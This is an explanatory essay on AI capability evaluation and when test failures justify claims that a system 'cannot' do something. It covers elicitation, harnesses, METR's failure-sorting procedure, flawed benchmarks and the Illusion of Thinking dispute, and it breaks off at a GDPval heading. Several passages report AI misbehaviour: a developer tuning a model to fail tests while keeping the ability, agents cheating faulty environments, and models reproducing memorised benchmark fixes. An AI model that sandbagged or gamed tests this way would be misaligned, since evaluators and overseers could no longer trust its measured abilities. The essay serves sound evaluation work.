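# Telling narrow task failure from general incapacity in AI evaluation

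## What does it mean to say that an AI system cannot do something?

Developers, regulators, research institutes and customers evaluate AI systems to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they could cause. Some decisions rely on claims that a system cannot do something. A firm may keep a task in human hands because "the AI can't do it", and a regulator may treat a system as harmless because it cannot write working malware. The usual evidence for such claims is a failed test, but the system may have failed because it lacks one skill, because it lacks ability across a whole field, or because the testers tested it badly. Insurers and social security offices face a related question about people, since someone who can no longer do one job may still be able to do another.

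Take an invented case. A company sells an AI bookkeeper named Tally, and an accountancy firm tries it out on forty tasks from the books of small shops: entering invoices in the right accounts, matching the ledger to the bank statement, working out the sales tax due, closing the month. Tally completes six tasks correctly and fails thirty-four. Readers of the result might come away with any of these claims:

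- Tally failed most of these forty tasks.
- Tally cannot do bookkeeping.
- Tally cannot do office work.
- Tally is generally incapable.

The claim about the forty tasks describes what happened. The claims below it in the list are inferences, and each covers more untested work than the one above it.

### What the firm tested, and with what

Tally contains a *model*, in this case a large language model (LLM), which is a mathematical function with fixed parameters that takes a sequence of text fragments and scores every fragment that might come next. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin count only that function as the model. They treat everything else as background conditions of the test, including the program that cuts text into fragments, the rule for picking a fragment from the scores, the wording of the prompt and any filter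 on the output, because evaluators change these things from test to test while the parameters stay the same. They concede that the boundary is largely a convention, and that a feature that evaluators keep fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model.

Customers never use the model by itself. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *harness* for the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks progress. The model and harness together make up the *system*, and Tally is a system. This distinction matters for any claim that an AI "cannot" do something, because the same model may fail in one harness and succeed in another. In the textbook's example, models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well with explicit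 reasoning and checking steps. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what users can do with its help. Even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to do so with its help.

The forty tasks are the *task set*. The *task family* is the wider class of work that someone wants to make a claim about, here bookkeeping for small shops. A *benchmark* is a fixed task set with a scoring rule, which lets different testers compare results. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance, for instance by trying other prompts or supplying tools. The accountancy firm used Tally as it came, without any elicitation.

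### What follows from thirty-four failures

Failing some tasks does not imply failing all of them. The forty tasks are a tiny part of bookkeeping, so failing most of them does not prove that the system cannot do bookkeeping. That conclusion may still be reasonable, because thirty-four failures are evidence about how the system would do on a forty-first task. The strength of that evidence depends on how the firm chose the tasks, and there is a formal theory of how.

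A second confusion is between "not generally capable" and "generally incapable". Suppose office work divides into twenty task families, among them bookkeeping, scheduling, correspondence and filing. Call a system generally capable if it succeeds at all twenty, and generally incapable if it fails at eighteen or more under fair conditions. One failed family is enough to make "generally capable" false, but it does very little to make "generally incapable" true. A system that fails at anything from one family to seventeen is neither, and that wide middle is where one should expect to find most systems. If Tally fails at bookkeeping and succeeds at other families, it has a *narrow failure*; *general incapacity* is the condition of failing at nearly all the families in a stated domain. (Because of the "nearly", even general incapacity would not strictly imply that Tally cannot do bookkeeping. Bookkeeping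 could be one of the exceptions.)

"Tally cannot do office work" is ambiguous. It can mean that Tally could not fill a whole office job, in which case failure at bookkeeping is enough to establish the claim for any job that includes bookkeeping. It can also mean that Tally cannot do any part of office work, in which case the bookkeeping result covers only one of twenty task families.

The claims also differ in what would refute them. The claim that Tally failed the thirty-four tasks is refuted if the answer key turns out to be wrong for most of them, and this requires no further testing. "Tally cannot do bookkeeping" is refuted if someone finds fair conditions under which Tally reliably succeeds on a good sample of bookkeeping tasks; a single lucky success would not be enough. Reliable scheduling would refute the strong reading of "cannot do office work". "Generally incapable" is harder to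 refute because it is compatible with a few exceptions. In the example of twenty families, Tally would have to succeed at three. If nobody has specified the domain, nothing could refute the claim, which is a reason not to make it.

With people, we can often safely infer a broad inability from one failure. An adult who cannot add seven ones will not be much use at algebra. But that inference relies on what we know about people. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) cites a machine that solved college-level mathematics problems but failed to add seven ones. Kozzy Voudouris, of the Kinds of Intelligence programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, treats this mixture of striking ability and striking failure as the basic puzzle of current AI. An evaluator therefore has to establish, rather than assume, that Tally's failure at tasks ordinarily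 considered easy predicts failure at harder ones. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) makes the same point with a hypothetical chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. It is not clear that either "good at chess" or "bad at chess" correctly describes such a program.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished *competence*, a speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that language in concrete situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence. If every slip showed a gap in knowledge, hardly anyone would know their own language. Performance directly reflects competence only in an idealised speaker with no distractions or memory limits, so linguists have to use imperfect data to infer the rules that real speakers have mastered.

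Firestone used examples from infants and animals to apply the distinction to machines. Babies expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their favourite toys. When psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float in the air than at objects that rest on a surface. Poor motor control is enough to explain the dropped toys. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they also have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it became much more reasonable to say that the ability to learn a language was missing.

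Firestone wants the same treatment for machines, and he gives examples of both outcomes. Image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels and have no way to answer "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restricted choice, the people agreed with the machine's label more often than chance would predict. In contrast, Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Firestone goes through the other possible explanations (blurred vision, an unfair choice of labels, a task better suited to humans) and finds that none applies. That result concerns one type of network from before 2020 and has no bearing on what current systems can do, but the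 method is a good model for justifying the word "cannot", because it removes the obstacles one at a time and checks whether the failure remains.

Chomsky defines competence in terms of what a speaker knows, and many people would deny that software knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this problem by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They also complain, with some justification, that researchers studying language models almost always use the distinction to ask whether a model that scores well really has an ability, and seldom to ask whether one that scores badly really lacks it. They call the habit of reading every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight",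 because it ignores auxiliary causes such as an awkward answer format or too little computing time.

Van Duijn and colleagues write in their chapter on cognition that a single test result cannot establish that a system has a capacity or prove that it lacks one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that the rest of the evidence supports. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that good output alone does not prove a cognitive competence, because systems with very different internal workings can produce the same output.

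An enthusiast can explain away any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion. They call a failure auxiliary if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that produce success when things go well. This criterion is hard to apply, as a dispute over analogies between letter strings shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human scores on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which is a different skill from analogy and one that language models perform badly without a tool.

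The same dispute could arise over Tally if its model picked the right accounts but added up the columns wrongly. The bad sums are an auxiliary problem for a shop that only wants a correct ledger and is happy to supply a calculator, but addition is part of the task if the claim is about bookkeeping without tools. The person making the claim has to say which family of tasks they mean, because no fact about the model settles whether addition counts as bookkeeping.

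### Harding and Sharadin's account

"Capacity under ideal conditions" also leaves open how ideal the conditions may be. Harding and Sharadin try to give a better definition, which requires a model to succeed reliably across a range of tasks. They reach it by repairing a cruder one, on which a model has an ability if it succeeds at one task under one set of conditions. The cruder definition would count lucky successes. To show this, they imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and prints random text. Any answer, including a perfect set of accounts, has some tiny chance of appearing in its output, but nobody would want to say that UNIFORM can do accounts.

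The crude view is also too harsh, because a system can have an ability and still fail under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may fail to do so in a dim room, even though he still has the ability. This suggests that a model has an ability if there is *some* set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners work with this idea, but they think it is still too permissive. Kevin might pass a test because he has memorised the vases in it. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

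Their own proposal adds a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably a success whenever doing that task is the best explanation of the output. As shorthand for this best-explanation condition, they say that the model "tries", without claiming that it has intentions. To find out whether an output counts as a try, the evaluator checks that it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. For Tally, raising an invoice from 230 to 240 should alter the entry, but rewording the request should not. The evaluator then runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not tries, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining outputs are reliably correct.

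Discarding outputs that are not attempts at the task matters a great deal for claims of inability. Suppose that on twenty of the forty tasks Tally only recommended consulting a qualified accountant. Those outputs fail the customer, but they are not attempts at bookkeeping. Excluding them doubles the success rate from six in forty to six in twenty, which is still poor.

Harding and Sharadin name several weaknesses in their account. Their test uses only outputs, so it cannot separate two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour, and for some tasks (translation, perhaps) nearly every change to the input matters. They also worry about a model with safety training so perfect that it never attempted, say, hate speech under any prompt. Most of us would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. UNIFORM raises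 a similar difficulty. Its output changes at random under every rewording, so it never "tries" to do accounts. If the definition is read as a plain if-then statement, a system that never tries also never fails when it tries, and so counts as able. Harding and Sharadin's procedure guards against this by advising caution about any model that "tries" on only a narrow range of tasks. Because the verdict in such cases depends on that caution, it seems right to make it a rule that a verdict either way needs a minimum number of attempts.

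### A model that needs the right prompt

Suppose the accountants give Tally's model a longer prompt, with three worked entries and an instruction to write out a running balance, and it now completes thirty-six of forty new tasks. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model had the ability all along, because there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds. The accountants still have to check that the prompt does not supply the solution. If the worked entries contain the answers, for example, the model's score will drop when the accountants change the invoices.

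If the company sets Tally's prompt and customers cannot change it, Tally as sold still fails at bookkeeping, even if the underlying model can do it. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with the idea of an ability relative to a deployment, in which the evaluator varies only what a real user could vary. In their example, a model with a harmful ability sits behind a perfect output filter. The model keeps the ability, but the model and filter together lack it. So "the model can do bookkeeping" and "Tally, as sold, cannot" may both be true, and two people could argue over them without noticing that they are describing different systems.

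Researchers disagree about how much searching for a better prompt is fair. In their HELM evaluation framework, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same style of prompt because they saw prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that different models have different obstacles, so identical conditions may favour one model over another, and that each model should get the conditions that suit it best. Their argument looks stronger for claims about what a model *cannot* do, because failure under a prompt that happens to suit some other model is poor evidence of inability.

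Their account also makes inability much harder to prove than ability. One good prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it cannot, an evaluator would have to rule out every permissible prompt, tool and setting, which is not feasible. In practice, a finding of inability therefore means that evaluators searched for the ability and did not find it, and the finding is only as reliable as the search was thorough. Harding and Sharadin suggest one way to measure how hard an ability is to bring out, which is the amount of extra training it takes. If the model needs very little, it probably had the ability already.

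### A model that succeeds one time in fifty

Now suppose that no prompt helps much, and Tally's model gets one bookkeeping task right in fifty attempts. For a shop that needs its accounts done, this is clearly inability, but for other purposes it may not be. Harding and Sharadin note that the required reliability depends on the ability, and that even a single instance of hate speech may be cause for concern.

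Whether a model that succeeds on one task in fifty lacks the ability also depends on what happened in the other forty-nine cases. If all of them were wrong entries, the success rate among attempts is 2%. If all of them were refusals, the model made one attempt and got it right, which is too little evidence for any verdict. If the fifty tasks were of different kinds, and the one success was an entry for bank charges, which the model gets right every time, then the model has an ability, but for a smaller family of tasks than the one tested.

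A model that usually fails a task may still succeed if it can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, in fifty attempts and about 98% in two hundred. In practice, attempts are seldom independent, and a model that gets a task wrong may keep making the same mistake. Repeated attempts are also useful only if someone can pick out the correct one. That is difficult with accounts, since incorrect books can still balance. It is easy with a password or a piece of code that either runs or does not, so a harness that keeps retrying could turn a model that nearly always fails into a system that nearly always succeeds. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them.

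### What a verdict of inability has to state

"Tally cannot do bookkeeping" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies four things. The first is the task family, which determines whether arithmetic errors count against Tally and whether handling bank charges correctly counts in its favour. The second is the test conditions, meaning the harness, tools, prompts and amount of elicitation, because the same model failed with one prompt and passed with another. The third is the reference period, which covers the test dates, the system version and the working time allowed for each task; a new version next month would be a different system to test. The fourth is the success threshold, including how many attempts the system may make.

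For the accountancy firm, the result might read: "Between 1 and 12 September 2026, version 2.1 of Tally could not complete nine in ten of the monthly bookkeeping tasks of small shops. It ran in the harness and with the fixed prompt that customers receive, and had thirty minutes and one attempt per task." The forty tasks may not be enough to support even this claim, but anyone who doubts it can check it by running more tasks of the same kind under the same conditions.

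## How can evaluators tell a failure of the system from a failure of the test?

Before the accountancy firm records a verdict on Tally, someone should check what happened in each of the thirty-four failed tasks. Suppose the test software cut off the invoice halfway down the page in five of them. No bookkeeper could have entered those invoices correctly, so those failures are not evidence about Tally. The score of six in forty still counts them the same as the tasks where Tally put a payment in the wrong account.

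METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, published a procedure for sorting such cases in 2024. The procedure is mainly for *agents*, which are systems that work through tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line. METR wants the final score to represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, which may be more than it did during testing. Someone who steals the model can train it further, and users of a public model will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Doing all the improvement work in advance would take too many resources, so evaluators do a modest amount and then judge which remaining failures could easily be fixed with more work.

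### METR's procedure

Evaluators need a development set of tasks, which they may study and practise on, and a test set, which they save for the final score. They train the model to at least follow instructions and use tools. They also give it the best harness they have, with room to write out its reasoning, a command line, and a way to handle tasks too long for its *context* (the amount of text a model can process at once). If they have several versions of the model or harness, they use the one that performs best.

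Then they run the development tasks, read what went wrong, and sort the failures into three kinds, each with its own rule.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works for nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
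| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to remove them | Leave them as failures |
| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Look for a general improvement, or decide to excuse them | Leave what remains as failures, or excuse them if that was the decision |

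The evaluators repeat this until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major kind of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important.

Failures caused by bugs always count as spurious, whether the bug is in the harness, the task or the scoring. METR's examples include a missing file, an automatic marker that gives the wrong result, and a website that blocks the agent because it behaves like a bot. Bad habits are harder to classify. An agent may do half the task and suggest that a human finish it, or describe the work instead of doing it. METR treats such a habit as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, a language model could learn to spot it, and the errors mostly go in the same direction. An extra line in the prompt may be enough to correct an agent that always stops early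 because it overestimates the cost of carrying on. It won't help if the agent's estimates are sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, so that failure counts as real.

After the test run, the evaluators explain every failed run in writing, and a third-party reviewer can check these explanations against the transcripts. The reviewer confirms that no spurious failures are still counted. For each remaining failure, the reviewer checks that the evaluators tried to fix the problem on the development set, did not encounter it there, or had already addressed the five biggest problems. The evaluators also state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

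Some warning signs are visible in the scores alone. If six runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators overfitted the system to the development tasks. In its companion protocol, METR also asks for repeated runs, because results can vary a great deal even with the same agent and prompt. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is below some threshold should keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, or else treat the model as above it.

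METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation following them or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to treatment as expected. The boundary between spurious and real failures looks especially weak, because whether a failure has an "obvious fix" depends on who is looking and how much time they have. METR had this problem when it tested OpenAI's o1 models. A little work on the harness raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended, so it could not put a confident upper limit on what the models could do.

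### How much the set-up changes the score

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports how much scores can change when the model stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair jobs on real software, changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The wording of the prompt mattered much less on GPQA Diamond, a simpler test of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

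Evaluators usually send questions to a company that hosts the model rather than running large models on their own machines, and the choice of company also affects the result. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers, some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some had lower length limits than they advertised. In one case the reasoning effort setting didn't reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that read the values off Epoch's chart, the model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others.

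Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so an evaluator who happened to choose a bad provider might conclude that GLM-4.6 knows little science. The low figures are partly due to Epoch's setup. To measure the providers, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and marked it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It normally clears such errors before publishing results. Under METR's scheme, nearly all of these failures are spurious. An evaluator would find them by reading the raw output, since the average score would not reveal them.

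The two are harder to tell apart when neither set-up is faulty. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two headline results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

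The testers also used different reasoning effort settings for these headline figures. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Bigio and Sanders looked through the model's attempts after it did surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score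 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells this model and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the finding.

In its 2024 list, METR classifies difficulty fitting the essential information from a long task into the available context as a real failure. In both ARC-AGI-3 experiments, much of the apparent inability to learn disappeared once the harness handled that job differently. A failure that one team reasonably calls real may therefore become spurious when someone builds a better tool, so evaluators should date that label along with the rest of their verdict.

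Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to compare several companies' models under equal conditions should use the Standard harness, as ARC Prize does. Someone who wants to know whether Astra can learn these games at all should use the higher figure, because success in one fair set-up shows that it can. A customer should ask which harness is closer to the product they would buy, and OpenAI says its products keep reasoning and condense history. The 62.7% is still informative about the narrower ability to decide what to write down when nothing else will be kept. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under that restriction.

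Evaluators should not compare one model's score on one harness with another model's score on a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, did this, and that TNW had printed it too. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

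### When the marker rejects correct work

Every problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report or request that programmers resolved in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the old code, and its repair must pass hidden tests. Those tests came with the original programmers' solution, and they sometimes check for details of it that aren't in the report.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset, so it had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of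 the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description did not request. The remaining faulty problems had other defects.

In one problem, the model must change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before the tests start. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three issues with a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue in the description and failed on the other two.

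The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble with them, and not to the other 362. That is 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of all 500. If no system could pass a faulty problem, the best possible score would be about 84%, and a system that scored 80.9% would have failed hardly any sound ones. This assumption is too generous, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and a system that passes some faulty problems must have failed more sound ones to get the same score.

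OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked them all and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed, so the audit may have missed some broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post reporting an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's "broken" category is wider because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

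These audits make it harder to infer inability from failure. As systems improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures, because a good system passes the sound tasks and fails mainly those that nobody could reasonably pass. When a system fails 60% of a mostly sound benchmark, most of the failures are due to the system's limitations, but when only the last 20% of tasks remain, most of the failures may be due to faults in the benchmark. Developers tend to study that last 20% most closely when they ask what AI still cannot do.

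### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a paper that newspapers took as proof that AI systems cannot really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out a long train of thought before they answer. They used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and a program that checked every move:

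- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
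- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 *tokens* (fragments of text) per answer. On every puzzle, accuracy fell as size increased and then collapsed to nearly zero, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi and three pairs for River Crossing. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

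One of two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had tested the models on such puzzles and marked them wrong for failing, which is clearly a spurious failure. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves those puzzles out, but the reason it gives is that they need a larger boat, which would change the nature of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only eleven moves.

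Lawsen's other objection is that a long list of moves may not fit in the answer. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for twelve disks or perhaps thirteen. Lawsen also cites an answer in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid running too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks, they nearly always got it right. Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

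The revised Apple paper drops everything above twelve disks, but the output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well below the limit and suggests that the models stop before they reach it. But a model that only stopped early should leave an incomplete list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around the fortieth move with eight disks and within the first hundred with ten. They also checked whether randomness in how models pick the next word caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with the randomness switched off; with it on, the model got 18.2% right at eight and collapsed at nine.

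The successful programs show that the models can state the method, which is unsurprising for a puzzle that appears in many programming courses. Apple's test asked the models to carry out the method by hand for hundreds of steps. That is a different task family, and a model that can write the program may still fail to execute it, so the programs don't settle whether the system or the test failed either.

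Other researchers then changed the test to see whether the failures would persist. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, enough for the answer lengths that Apple had reported. It concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

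The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 correct moves. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. They conclude that the earlier failures depended on the unsolvable puzzles. That seems to go too far, because Apple's models had also failed with three pairs, which is solvable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a different model. The improvement may be due as much to the better model as to the better test. Separating the two effects would require giving Apple's models and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same solvable puzzles.

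The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that several reasoning models of 2025, working without tools, could not carry out a few hundred moves of a simple procedure without an error. A small, constant error rate per move may be enough to produce most of the apparent collapse on larger puzzles. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it completes the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, with eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time, and with ten disks (1,023 moves) about three times in a hundred thousand.

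A constant error rate does not explain all of the data. It would put the first mistake at about the same place with ten disks as with twelve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than a hundred moves with ten and failed before the fiftieth with twelve. It also made its first mistake in River Crossing after about four moves, which suggests trouble with the puzzle itself. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of that puzzle are rare on the web, and they acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning. Their inference from these puzzles to barriers in reasoning as a whole is therefore the weakest part of their paper, whether or not the objections about token limits are correct.

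### Excusing too many failures

Evaluators who know about broken tests and bad harnesses may excuse too many failures. METR warns that its procedure overestimates a model's ability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimates it if they overlook fixable ones. The riskiest option in the procedure is to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, because this assumes that the model would have done everything else right.

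The firm would do much better to repair the software and rerun Tally's five truncated invoices than to count them as successes. If it can't rerun them, it should leave them out and report six in thirty-five. Counting them as successes would raise the score from six in forty to eleven in forty, but Tally succeeded on only six of the thirty-five tasks it could read in full, or 17%, so one would expect it to get about one of the five right with the whole page in view.

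METR's rules deliberately favour higher scores. Evaluators may not lower the total through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat, and they need specific evidence of memorisation before they throw out a task with a suspiciously high score. This makes sense for safety claims that depend on elicitation, where underestimating a model could be dangerous. The same bias would mislead a shop that wants to know whether Tally can keep its books.

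Successes can be spurious too. Epoch AI notes that faulty test environments let agents cheat, and that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or pages that contain parts of a problem. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, one hidden test required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not call for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's published history. OpenAI probed three models for such memorization, including one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

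SWE-bench Pro contains both kinds of error, and we can calculate a minimum for the spurious successes. OpenAI's human reviewers found that at most 66% of the tasks are sound, yet the best systems passed 80.3%, so they must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, which the reviewers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the systems passed all of the tasks with that fault, they must also have passed other broken tasks that make up at least about 5% of the benchmark, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

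An evaluator who reads only the failed runs will find only the mistakes in the test that lower the score, so each correction will raise the estimate. The accountancy firm should therefore also read Tally's six successes, and check that the entries are right and that the answers were not in the same folder as the invoices.

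## How should the tasks be chosen, and how many failures are enough?

After reading every run and setting aside the five truncated invoices, the accountancy firm found that Tally completed six of thirty-five tasks. How far this result applies to bookkeeping for small shops depends on where the tasks came from. If someone on the staff picked the entries that caused the most trouble last year, Tally may do far better on ordinary ones. If all the tasks came from one shop with a peculiar ledger, the firm has mostly learned how Tally handles that ledger.

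To support a claim about a whole task family, an evaluator has to name the domain, list the tasks in it and draw a sample from the list. They must also decide what counts as a pass and find out how often competent people pass. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2026, likewise puts defining the objective and choosing the benchmark before any testing. Measuring how often people pass is easy to forget, but it shows whether the pass mark is reasonable. If the firm's own bookkeepers get only thirty-two of forty tasks right without phoning the shop, a pass mark of nine in ten would imply that they can't do bookkeeping.

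Last year's ledgers are a complete list of the entries the firm's clients needed, so a computer can pick forty of them at random. No such record exists for office work or remote work as a whole, so researchers who want to test AI on these domains have to construct a list. Two benchmarks from October 2025 used lists constructed in different ways and gave very different impressions of what AI could do.

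### GDPval: tasks from salaried occupations

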